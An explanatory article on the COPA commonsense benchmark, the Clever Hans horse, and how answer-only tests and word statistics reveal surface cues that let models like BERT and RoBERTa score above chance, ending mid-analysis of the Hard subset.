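# Surface cues in the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) and other commonsense benchmarks

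## The COPA test and the Clever Hans problem

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) tests computer programs on everyday causal reasoning, using 1,000 short English questions with two possible answers each. Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon presented it in March 2011 at a Stanford symposium on commonsense reasoning. The symposium's proceedings also list Hector Levesque's Winograd Schema Challenge, another test built from very short questions. COPA became one of the main benchmarks in its field. In 2019 researchers found that the wording of its answers gives some of them away, enough for a program to do better than chance without reading the question. COPA therefore illustrates how hard it is to say what a high score on a reasoning test is evidence of.

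Each COPA question gives a premise and two alternatives, and asks which alternative is the more plausible cause or result of the premise. In an example from Gordon's web page *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the test's official site, the premise is "The man broke his toe" and the question asks for its cause. The alternatives are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". A system gets one point for each question it answers correctly. Since the alternatives are in random order, guessing earns 50% on average, which is the chance level.

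Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, contrast COPA with tests of entailment, where one sentence has to follow from another. In COPA, the correct alternative is only more plausible than the other. A man who loses his balance on a ladder may grab the gutter and stay up, but human readers still have no trouble choosing "He fell off the ladder" over "He climbed up the ladder". COPA tests this sort of ordinary, fallible judgement.

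### How the authors wrote the questions

Most of the skill in writing a COPA question goes into the wrong alternative. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) describe how the questions are written. The question writer starts with two events that have a clear causal link, using one as the premise and the other as the correct alternative. The writer then adds a third event as the wrong alternative, which should be related to the premise in meaning or time but have no salient causal link to it.

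This rule exists because causes and effects tend to appear near each other in text, but so do many things that are merely related. If the wrong answer to the toe question had been about interest rates, a program could have found the right one by topic alone, since feet are related to toes and interest rates aren't. The wrong answer mentions a sock because socks are related to toes too. In another question, the premise is that a man fell unconscious, and the alternatives are that an assailant struck him on the head or took his wallet. Both alternatives mention the assailant and fit a robbery, so the topic doesn't help in choosing between them. The first is correct because a blow to the head knocks people out and losing a wallet doesn't.

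Gordon and colleagues drew topics at random from personal stories on weblogs and from subject headings in a Library of Congress thesaurus for pictures. Two raters then answered the questions. Gordon and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters disagreed on 26 of the 1,000 questions, which were replaced with new ones on which they agreed.

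This is a good check, but it establishes only that each question, read as a whole, has an answer that people accept. The raters saw the premise, so we can't tell from their agreement how well someone could do with the two alternatives alone.

Gordon and colleagues shuffled the finished questions and divided them into a development set of 500, for building and adjusting a system, and a test set of 500, for scoring it. They deliberately supplied no training set of solved examples for a program to learn from, because they wanted competitors to find a source of causal knowledge in any text collection or database they liked, rather than win by a clever choice of learning algorithm. Later researchers did not keep to the spirit of this. Kavumba, Inoue, Heinzerling and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, note that supervised systems use the development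 set as training data. They did the same, using nine tenths of it for training and one tenth for choosing the best version of the model.

Training on COPA's own answers gave programs a new way to get the questions right. A program trained on about 450 of these answers can learn anything the correct ones happen to share, including habits of the people who wrote them. A program that only counts words in old novels can't learn these patterns because it isn't trained on COPA's answers.

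### Pointwise mutual information

The early systems nearly all rested on one statistic, pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would if each were scattered through the text independently:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the share of text windows (of, say, 25 words) that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A PMI of 0 means that the two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. Each additional point means that they appear together twice as often relative to chance.

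The ladder question can illustrate the calculation with invented counts. In a collection of one million windows, "balance" occurs in 2,000, "ladder" in 1,000, "fell" in 5,000 and "climbed" in 2,000. If "balance" and "fell" were independent, they would share 2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 windows. If they actually share 160, the ratio is 16 and the PMI is 4. The same calculation gives the PMI of the other pairs.

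| Word in premise | Word in alternative | Shared windows expected by chance | Shared windows found | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance | fell | 10 | 160 | 4 |
| ladder | fell | 5 | 40 | 3 |
| balance | climbed | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ladder | climbed | 2 | 64 | 5 |

A simple way to combine the pairs is to average them. "Fell" gets 3.5 and "climbed" gets 2.5, so the program picks the right answer. Without the word "balance", though, it would have picked "climbed", whose association with "ladder" is the strongest in the table and is a deliberate distractor required by the authoring rule. The formula also gives the same value for (x, y) as for (y, x), so in this plain form it cannot tell a cause from an effect.

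### Scores from 2011 to 2019

COPA was first used in a public contest in 2012, as Task 7 of SemEval, a workshop where research teams test their systems on shared problems. Only one team finished, from the University of Texas at Dallas, with two entries. The first computed PMI over bigrams (pairs of words that stand close together) in 8.4 million documents of mostly news text. The second added other evidence, such as counts of cause-and-effect patterns and of positive and negative words, and used a standard learning method to weigh all the evidence. They scored 61.8% and 63.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

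*Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (Gordon, Bejan and Sagae, 2011) had already reported about the same accuracy with a simpler method. Its best system used plain PMI between single words, counted over personal stories from weblogs. The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Sixteen gigabytes of Project Gutenberg books gave 58.8%, while under two gigabytes of weblog stories gave 65.2%. Ten times as many stories gave 65.4%, a gain of one question on a test of this size.

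On 500 questions, random guessing scores within about 4.4 points of 50% 19 times out of 20. Even the weakest of these systems therefore did better than guessing. None came close to human accuracy, which Gordon and colleagues put at 99%.

| Year | System | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | PMI, Project Gutenberg books | 58.8% |
| 2011 | PMI, about 1 million weblog stories | 65.2% |
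| 2011 | PMI, about 10 million weblog stories | 65.4% |
| 2012 | PMI over bigrams, news text | 61.8% |
| 2012 | Bigram PMI with other features | 63.4% |
| 2016 | PMI with causal connectives | 70.2% |
| 2017 | PMI with connectives and phrases | 71.4% |
| 2019 | BERT-large, four reported results | 70.5% to 76.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa-large, two reported results | 87.7% to 90.6% |

The figures from 2016 onwards are those that Kavumba and colleagues collected or measured.

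The organisers wrote that the 2012 scores "cast some doubt" on whether large text collections readily yield the information that COPA questions need, and they were sure that simple correlations between nearby words would not be enough. They thought that even a program that could identify every causal relation in an enormous collection of suitable stories would struggle to match people. They suggested that progress might require systems that treat the premise as a new situation and work out what could have led to it and what could result from it, an approach closer to automated logic.

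Instead, researchers built BERT, a neural network that learns from text in two ways. It learns to fill in words missing from a passage and to predict whether the second sentence in a pair could follow the first. The large version has 340 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. RoBERTa is a variant of similar size with an improved training procedure that omits the sentence-pair task. After this general training, researchers fine-tune the network by training it a little further on examples of one task.

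For COPA the fine-tuning is quite simple. Kavumba and colleagues join the premise to each alternative in turn, always with the cause first and the effect second. The network turns each joined text into a list of numbers, z, and a final layer turns that list into a single score, y = w·z + b, where the weights w and the constant b are learned from the training questions. The alternative with the higher score is the answer. During training, the procedure adjusts all the parameters so as to make the loss small:

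loss = −log [ exp(y_correct) / (exp(y_correct) + exp(y_wrong)) ]

The loss falls whenever the correct alternative's score rises relative to the wrong one's, whatever the reason. A network can therefore lower the loss by learning that hammers can injure toes, or by learning that certain words are more common in correct alternatives. Only the training examples can force it to learn one rather than the other.

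In 2019 COPA also became part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks that researchers used to rank general-purpose models. Roemmele and Gordon report that the best system there reached almost 85% that year. Large language models have since come close to a perfect score.

This doesn't strictly refute the organisers, because they had ruled out only simple correlation between nearby words, and BERT and RoBERTa are more complex than that. But these networks got most of their training from running text, with no logical machinery of the kind the organisers had in mind, and RoBERTa closed most of the gap to human performance. So either text holds much more usable causal knowledge than the organisers feared, or part of the rise in scores came from something other than causal knowledge. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because both lead to the same right answers. Psychologists had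 met this problem long before, with a horse called Clever Hans.

### The horse of Mr. von Osten

In 1904, Mr. von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, gave free daily demonstrations of his horse Hans. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot. He added fractions, giving the numerator and then the denominator, and named the factors of 28. He also read German words, told the time, knew the calendar and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

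Fraud, the obvious suspicion, does not seem to explain Hans's responses. He would respond to visitors even when his master was away. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. Several zoologists said they were convinced. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, in which Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

Pfungst first asked Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew, because a horse that could really calculate would not need a questioner who knew the answer. To test reading, the experimenters held up cards with numerals that only the horse could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans knew both. They alternated each kind of trial with ordinary ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that failures could not be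 blamed on the horse being tired or out of sorts.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a named word on a placard | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In the run of numeral trials that Pfungst prints, Hans's wrong answers were all too high. He tapped 14 for 8, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3. A horse would make errors like these if it could start tapping but was waiting for a cue to stop.

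Von Osten's circle explained such failures by saying that Hans could sense when a questioner was ignorant and lost respect for him. The next experiment avoided this objection because the questioner always knew the number and only his visibility changed. Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders, stood to one side and asked for a number, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see Pfungst and 6% of the time (2 of 35 answers) when he could not.

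A control that removes only part of a cue can make the cue look irrelevant, as an earlier test with smaller blinders showed. Hans strained to look around them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. He got 72% of those uncertain trials right. Anyone who counted them as unseen, as von Osten did, would have found Hans right on about half of all "unseen" questions and concluded that he did not need to see the questioner.

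Pfungst then found the signal. After asking a question, people bent their head and trunk very slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their head up very slightly, and he stopped. They neither intended nor noticed these movements. Pfungst also confirmed that Hans relied on them. The horse failed when a questioner held the movements back, and tapped whatever number the questioner wanted when he made them on purpose.

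Another result bears closely on COPA. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question even if the questioner only spoke it inwardly. Pfungst tried not asking the question at all, even inwardly, and Hans answered just as well. Pfungst also noticed that Hans never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to count. Hans had therefore reached his answers without using the problem.

### From the horse to the benchmark

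Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a system gives correct answers by reading unintended cues instead of doing the task. In a written test, the counterpart of the head jerk is a surface cue, a feature of wording or form that predicts the correct answer without the reasoning the test calls for. A cue that comes from the way people wrote or collected the questions is usually called an annotation artifact. Writers can introduce these cues without noticing, just as von Osten moved his head without noticing, so their care and good faith are weak evidence that a dataset is free of such cues.

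Pfungst's method carries over well to benchmarks. He identified a suspected cue, removed it while leaving the rest of the task unchanged, and checked whether Hans still succeeded. Observing more successful performances would have achieved little, since thousands of spectators had already seen them. Researchers can remove a cue from a benchmark by balancing how often words appear in right and wrong answers. They can also remove a part of the problem that a real solution needs, as Pfungst did when he left out the question.

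When a system fails without its cue, this shows only that it relied on the cue, not that it could never have learned the task. Pfungst went further and concluded that Hans could not count at all, which was fair given scores near zero across so many tasks. With a neural network, researchers can test whether it could have learned the task without the cue, because unlike a horse, it can be restarted from the same point and trained on different examples.

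The simplest version of the experiment for COPA is an answer-only test, in which the model sees the two alternatives without the premise. Without the broken toe, neither the sock nor the hammer is the better explanation, so a model should score 50% if the alternatives contain no surface cues. Kavumba and colleagues ran this test, and the model scored above 50%.

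## Word counts and answer-only tests on COPA

The answer-only test in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* followed several similar tests on other language datasets. Some of those datasets leak far more about the correct answer than COPA does, so they are a useful comparison for judging how serious COPA's problem is.

### Earlier answer-only tests

The dataset most like COPA is the Story Cloze Test, in which a program reads the first four sentences of a short story and chooses between two endings. For each story, one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote both the right and the wrong ending, so a program could not tell them apart by recognising the author. Both endings had to sound sensible on their own. The designers tried nine simple methods on the finished test, and each scored close to chance.

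Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a classifier on the story endings alone. Its only features were the length of the ending, short sequences of characters, and short sequences of words with each content word replaced by a grammatical label such as "noun". It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published result.

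The next datasets to fail were for natural language inference, in which a program reads a premise and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 such pairs. MultiNLI extends it to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other kinds of text. In 2018 two groups trained models on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network.

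| Dataset | Answer-only model | Accuracy | Accuracy without any cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze Test | Style classifier (Schwartz and colleagues) | 72.4% | 50% |
| SNLI | Word counts (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, two test sets | Word counts (Gururangan and colleagues) | 53.9% and 52.3% | 35.4% and 35.2% |
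| MultiNLI, two development sets | Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 55.5% and 55.2% | 35.5% and 35.2% |

For the inference datasets, the last column gives the score for always choosing the most common label. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and their model beat that score on six. It did no better on the other four, so training a large enough model does not guarantee a high answer-only score on every dataset.

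### How writing habits become cues

The SNLI workers saw the caption of a photograph and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Repeating this task encourages shortcuts. A quick way to contradict almost any caption is to write that the person in it is asleep, or that nobody is there. Poliak and colleagues found the word "Nobody" 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. For true sentences, workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For sentences that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made these sentences longer than the others. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

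The instructions may have taught the workers some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence about two dogs running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues later found "outdoors" and "animal" among the five words most typical of true sentences.

The differences in the Story Cloze Test are subtler, and laziness explains them less well. Right endings were slightly longer than wrong ones (8.75 words against 8.47) and had more pronouns. Wrong endings used more negative words, such as "hates", and more often began with a name. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that writers are in a different state of mind when they invent a sentence that doesn't fit than when they invent one that does. They did not test this hypothesis, but they point out that liars' prose differs from honest prose in some of the same ways.

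None of these habits makes any single question wrong. The pattern exists only across hundreds of questions, so someone who checks them one at a time, as COPA's two raters did, will not find a problem.

COPA carried the same risk, since its writers also wrote right and wrong answers under different constraints. Their instructions were to be as brief as possible and to avoid proper names and slang, which seems to have helped. When Schwartz and colleagues applied their Story Cloze classifier to COPA, it scored only 53.2%, which suggested that COPA had fairly few surface cues. They thought the instructions might explain the low score, but noted that COPA's small size could also be part of the reason.

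### Applicability, productivity and coverage

Kavumba and colleagues looked for cues by counting words. They used three measures from Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. For a word k in a dataset of n two-choice questions, the measures are:

applicability α_k = the number of questions in which k appears in exactly one of the two alternatives

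productivity π_k = (the number of those questions in which k is in the correct alternative) / α_k

coverage ξ_k = α_k / n

Applicability is the number of questions where the word appears in only one of the two alternatives, since otherwise it cannot help anyone choose. Productivity is how often a program would be right if it always chose the alternative containing the word. Coverage is the share of all questions where this rule can be applied.

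Four invented questions show how the counting works. Each asks for the cause of the premise.

| Premise | Correct alternative | Wrong alternative | Where "a" appears | Where "the" appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baby began to cry. | She dropped a toy. | She wore a hat. | Both | Neither |
| The kitchen filled with smoke. | I left a pan on the stove. | I washed the dishes. | Correct only | Both |
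| The boy got soaked. | He fell into a pond. | He walked past the pond. | Correct only | Wrong only |
| The driver slowed down. | The light turned red. | She passed a bakery. | Wrong only | Correct only |

The word "a" appears in only one alternative in each of the last three questions, so its applicability is 3 and its coverage is 3/4. That alternative is correct in two of the three, so the word's productivity is 2/3. "The" has an applicability of 2, a coverage of 2/4 and a productivity of 1/2. A program could therefore do better than chance here by preferring "a", but not by preferring "the".

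Niven and Kao regard a word as useful to a model when its productivity is above 1/m, where m is the number of possible answers. COPA has two alternatives, so the threshold is 50%. But a word with a productivity well below 50% is just as useful there, because a model can learn to avoid the alternative that contains it.

The measures also give the score of a program that knows one word and nothing else. It follows the word where it can and guesses everywhere else:

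accuracy = ξ · π + (1 − ξ) · ½ = ½ + ξ · (π − ½)

If π is below ½, the program chooses the alternative without the word, and 1 − π replaces π. In the invented example, the rule "choose the alternative with 'a'" would score ½ + ¾ · (⅔ − ½), or 62.5%.

### COPA's word table

Kavumba and colleagues applied the measures to COPA's 500 development questions and listed the five words with the highest coverage. The first four columns below come from their paper. The last two, calculated here from their counts, give the accuracy of the one-word rule and the p-value of a two-sided binomial test, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the word were equally likely to appear in either alternative.

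| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of one-word rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 51.6% | 0.145 |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% | 0.050 |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% | 51.6% | 0.097 |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% | 51.3% | 0.105 |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% | 50.5% | 0.560 |

These are very weak cues. "A" is in the correct alternative in 61 of 106 cases, where an even split would give 53. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. A program that used only this word would score 51.6% on a test of 500 questions, eight more right answers than guessing would give. Avoiding alternatives that contain "the" works slightly better, but this cue also just misses the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.0503).

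It is also unfair to judge each word as if it were the only one examined. COPA's alternatives contain hundreds of different words, and among that many, some will appear more often in right or wrong answers by chance. A noun can also take "a" or "the" but not both, so the imbalances in these two words may well be one imbalance counted twice.

The imbalances may still reflect more than chance. If correct alternatives really do contain "a" 57.5% of the time, 106 cases are too few to establish it, and about 170 would be needed. But the table alone does not support the claim that surface cues reveal COPA's answers.

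Other datasets have much stronger word cues. In Niven and Kao's dataset of arguments, the word "not" has a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%, enough for a rule based on that word alone to score 57%. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021) examines Commonsense Explanation, a task in which a model picks the reason a false statement makes no sense. "Not" is a strong cue there too, because the correct reason is often that something cannot be done. A RoBERTa model given only the three answer options answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

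Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, compared ten datasets using a word score they devised. A word scores high when it is strongly associated with one answer in the training data and is associated with the same answer in the test data. The highest-scoring word in COPA was "went" (3.6), compared with "sleeping" (14.0) in SNLI and "never" (10.4) in MultiNLI.

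### RoBERTa without the premise

Kavumba and colleagues then ran the answer-only test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the development questions without their premises, three times with different random starting points, and scored each model on the 500 test questions. The mean accuracy was 59.6%, and the runs varied by about 2.3 points around it.

This is far stronger evidence than the word table. With 500 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The mean is 9.6 points above chance, which is more than four standard errors. A guesser would do that well about once in 100,000 attempts. Even a run 2.3 points below the mean would be more than three standard errors above chance.

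Still, 59.6% is a modest score. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model can answer a share s of the questions from the alternatives alone and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/2, which is 59.6% when s is about 19%. The same calculation gives 45% for the Story Cloze Test.

The five words in the table cannot easily explain RoBERTa's high accuracy. If no two of them applied to the same question, their separate gains would add up to 6.9 points, for an accuracy of 56.9%. This estimate is generous because the words often appear in the same question, and a word chosen for its imbalance in one set of questions will usually be less imbalanced in the next. The model had not seen the test questions before.

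So the model must have combined cues that the table does not list, some of which are probably rarer words. Elsewhere in the paper, Kavumba and colleagues give productivities of 75% for "mother", 73% for "went" and 25% for "woman". Each applies to only a few questions, but combining several weak cues on the same question can quickly improve accuracy. A majority vote of three independent cues that are each right 57.5% of the time would be right 61.2% of the time.

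The cue may also be something other than particular words. Kavumba and colleagues suspected that correct alternatives might use more common words, and built a classifier that used only each word's frequency in English. It scored 53.5%, which was not significantly better than chance. Another possibility is that one event is more likely than the other, or has causes and effects that are more worth asking about. Poliak and colleagues found something similar in a dataset whose hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". A model that has learned that experts have minds and campaigns don't can label both correctly without a premise, which takes knowledge of the world but not the knowledge that the dataset's designers wanted to test.

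Kavumba and colleagues showed that the alternatives contain some kind of signal and that RoBERTa can learn it from about 450 examples. They attribute the 59.6% to the uneven distribution of words. This may be largely right, but their table doesn't establish it.

Huang and Zhu obtained a similar result when they trained models on complete COPA questions and removed the premises only from the test. BERT scored 60.0% and RoBERTa 58.4%, both well above chance. Two models without BERT's general training on large amounts of text scored 48.4% and 51.4%, but they had learned almost nothing from COPA, since they did about as badly with the premises included.

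In all these experiments, pretrained networks find the cues that give away the correct answer, while simpler classifiers mostly miss them. A plausible reason is that a pretrained network already represents similar words in similar ways. It can apply a pattern learned from "mother" to "father" even if "father" never occurred in its 450 training examples, whereas a program that counts words has to learn each word separately.

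### Whether models use the leak

The answer-only test shows that COPA's answer choices contain cues to the correct answer, but it does not show that a model which also sees the premise uses those cues. The model in the test is trained separately, on the answer choices alone, so it has only the cues to learn from.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took test examples that an answer-only model or a word-counting model had labelled correctly, drawn from SNLI and a related dataset. They then rewrote the context so that a different label became correct, and left the sentence with the suspected cues unchanged. A model that relies only on those cues will keep the old label and be wrong.

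They made 600 such examples, covering eight kinds of change from one label to another. An ordinary RoBERTa model, trained on the original leaky data, gave the new label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment. A word-counting model that was trained on the same data and also saw the whole text scored 16% on the SNLI examples and 24% on the others. Of the two models, only the word-counting one depended heavily on the leak.

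This may not generalise far. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, ran a broader check on ten datasets. They replaced one part of each input, such as the premise, with the same part of a randomly chosen example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Some models did rely on cues in the rest of the input, and this depended mainly on the dataset.

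Elazar and colleagues also explain why Huang and Zhu's method cannot settle the question for COPA. A model trained only on examples with a premise may behave strangely when the premise is removed, in which case its answers are poor evidence of how it works under normal conditions.

The distinction between a leak in a dataset and a model's use of it is now fairly standard, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats it in a study of AI systems that judge where other AI systems went wrong. Researchers still find the answer-only test useful for checking datasets. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a small classifier came close to the best scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, without seeing the questions. A new version of TruthfulQA was released in response. Answer-only scores are harder to interpret for large prompted models, which may work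 out the missing question from the options, as *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) points out.

For COPA, the natural next step is to check whether a model given the premise does better on the questions that the answer-only model solved (the Easy subset) than on the rest (the Hard subset). Comparing overall scores isn't a substitute, because the answer-only score is only a lower bound on how much the alternatives give away. RoBERTa reached 87.7% with the premise and 59.6% without it, but this doesn't mean that the leak accounts for at most 9.6 of the 37.7 points above chance. The 59.6% came from one model trained on about 450 examples, and a better model, or the same model with more examples, might score higher.

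### When an answer-only test finds nothing

For the same reason, an answer-only model's failure is poor evidence that a dataset is clean. On COPA, the style classifier of 2017 detected almost nothing, but RoBERTa detected a clear leak two years later. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that some cues cannot be detected by any answer-only model, however good.

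They demonstrate this with altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label, so the premise of a contradiction was just the word "Contradiction". A model given only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it cannot beat chance. A model that is also given the premise can score 100% by copying the label from it, without understanding the hypothesis.

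A premise-only test would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues built a second version in which neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone reveals the label. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
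| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once. Knowing only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains D, therefore gives no information about the label, but knowing both determines it.

Nobody builds a real dataset like this, so Feng and colleagues looked for a natural example in the original SNLI. Their answer-only model, based on BERT and given only the hypothesis, scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. With this extra word, the model correctly labeled about 15% of the examples it had previously gotten wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", the extra word was "camera", and the correct label was contradiction.

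Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact because no person would say that a camera contradicts a crying boy. This seems a little too strict. Children usually smile in photographs, so the word "camera" does make crying less likely, and a model that has picked this up has learned something true. But it has not done the task of comparing two complete sentences.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, kept COPA's premises but shuffled the words within each alternative, so that "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still averaged 78%, and they concluded that 78% of COPA questions contain cues that can be seen only when the alternatives are paired with the premise. That figure is too high, because a model that guessed every answer would score 50% without any cues. By the formula used above for the answer-only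 score, an accuracy of 78% corresponds to cues in about 56% of the questions.

It is also doubtful that all of these are surface cues. Shuffling destroys the grammar of "He dropped a hammer on his foot", but it keeps the words "dropped", "hammer" and "foot", which are more strongly associated with a broken toe than "sock" is. The early PMI systems used this kind of association and reached 71.4%. COPA was meant to test more than association, so by that standard it is a shortcut. Still, a model that connects hammers with broken toes has learned at least something about causes, unlike one that prefers "a" to "the" because of how COPA's alternatives were worded.

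## Scores on questions with and without surface cues

A model that uses the cues in COPA's alternatives should score higher on questions where those cues point to the right answer. To test this, Kavumba and colleagues divided the 500 test questions into Easy and Hard subsets. The Easy subset contains the 190 questions that the answer-only RoBERTa answered correctly in all three runs, and the Hard subset contains the other 310. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* reports how systems that also read the premise score on each subset.

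### The 2019 results

| System | Learned from COPA's answers | All 500 | Easy | Hard | Gap | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI, weblog stories (2011) | No | 65.4% | 65.8% | 65.2% | 0.6 | 0.835 |
| PMI over bigrams (2012) | No | 61.8% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 4.7 | 0.198 |
| Causal word pairs (2017) | No | 71.4% | 75.3% | 69.0% | 6.3 | 0.048 |
| Word frequency only | Yes | 53.5% | 57.4% | 51.3% | 6.1 | 0.098 |
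| BERT-large | Yes | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 | below 0.001 |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from an approximate randomization test, which randomly reassigns results to the two groups many times and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

BERT has the largest gap between Easy and Hard scores, and Kavumba and colleagues conclude that it relies on surface cues. They exaggerate when they attribute its improvement over the 2017 system "almost entirely" to the Easy questions. BERT is ahead by 8.6 points on Easy and 2.9 points on Hard, but there are many more Hard questions. It answers about 16 more Easy questions and about 9 more Hard questions correctly, so roughly a third of the improvement comes from Hard questions.

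The paper is inconsistent about RoBERTa. The abstract says that RoBERTa "does not appear to rely on superficial cues", but the discussion of the results says that the gap between its Easy and Hard scores "still suggests some reliance". The discussion fits the results better. BERT gets 16.1% of Easy questions and 28.1% of Hard ones wrong, while RoBERTa gets 8.4% and 14.7% wrong. RoBERTa's gap is about half of BERT's, but so are its error rates, so both models are about 1.75 times as likely to fail on a Hard question as on an Easy one. RoBERTa looks less dependent on cues than BERT only if the gap is measured in percentage points rather than as a ratio, and it isn't obvious which measure is better.

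The published p-values also look too small. A two-proportion test that counts each question once gives about 0.002 for BERT, 0.04 for RoBERTa and 0.13 for the 2017 system. The tiny published values for BERT and RoBERTa probably come from treating three runs on the same questions as separate evidence. Under the stricter test, BERT's gap is still convincing, RoBERTa's is borderline, and the 2017 system's could easily be due to chance.

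Later experiments add to the evidence for RoBERTa's gap. Kavumba and colleagues measured it again in 2021 on the same two subsets. Han and Wang (2021) fine-tuned four models on COPA's original development questions and published their Hard scores in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*. Two of the models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, are later relatives of BERT. The Easy scores for all four models are calculated here from their overall and Hard scores.

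| Model | Experiment | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Kavumba and colleagues, 2021 | 80.0% | 71.3% | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | Kavumba and colleagues, 2021 | 90.5% | 83.9% | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Han and Wang | 91.5% | 83.1% | 8.4 |
| BERT-large | Han and Wang | 82.4% | 61.6% | 20.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Han and Wang | 89.8% | 86.9% | 2.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | Han and Wang | 96.5% | 88.6% | 7.9 |

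RoBERTa-large has a gap of six to eight points in both papers. BERT's results are less stable. Its Hard score is 71.9% in one paper, slightly better than the 2017 system's, and 61.6% in the other, which is clearly worse. With so few training examples, small differences in the training procedure can evidently change scores considerably.

### What is in the Hard subset

The Hard questions seem to contain superficial cues, although Kavumba and colleagues describe them as having none. In their results, the answer-only model averaged 59.6%, or 298 right answers out of 500. By definition, it answered all 190 Easy questions correctly in every run. That leaves 108 right answers on the 310 Hard questions, an accuracy of 35%, which is well below chance.

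Some of this shortfall results from how the questions were selected. If a model guesses every answer in three runs, setting aside the questions it got right all three times removes only correct answers, which lowers its score on the rest to 43%. But 35% is lower than that, so the model must have been wrong on some Hard questions more consistently than it would have been by guessing.

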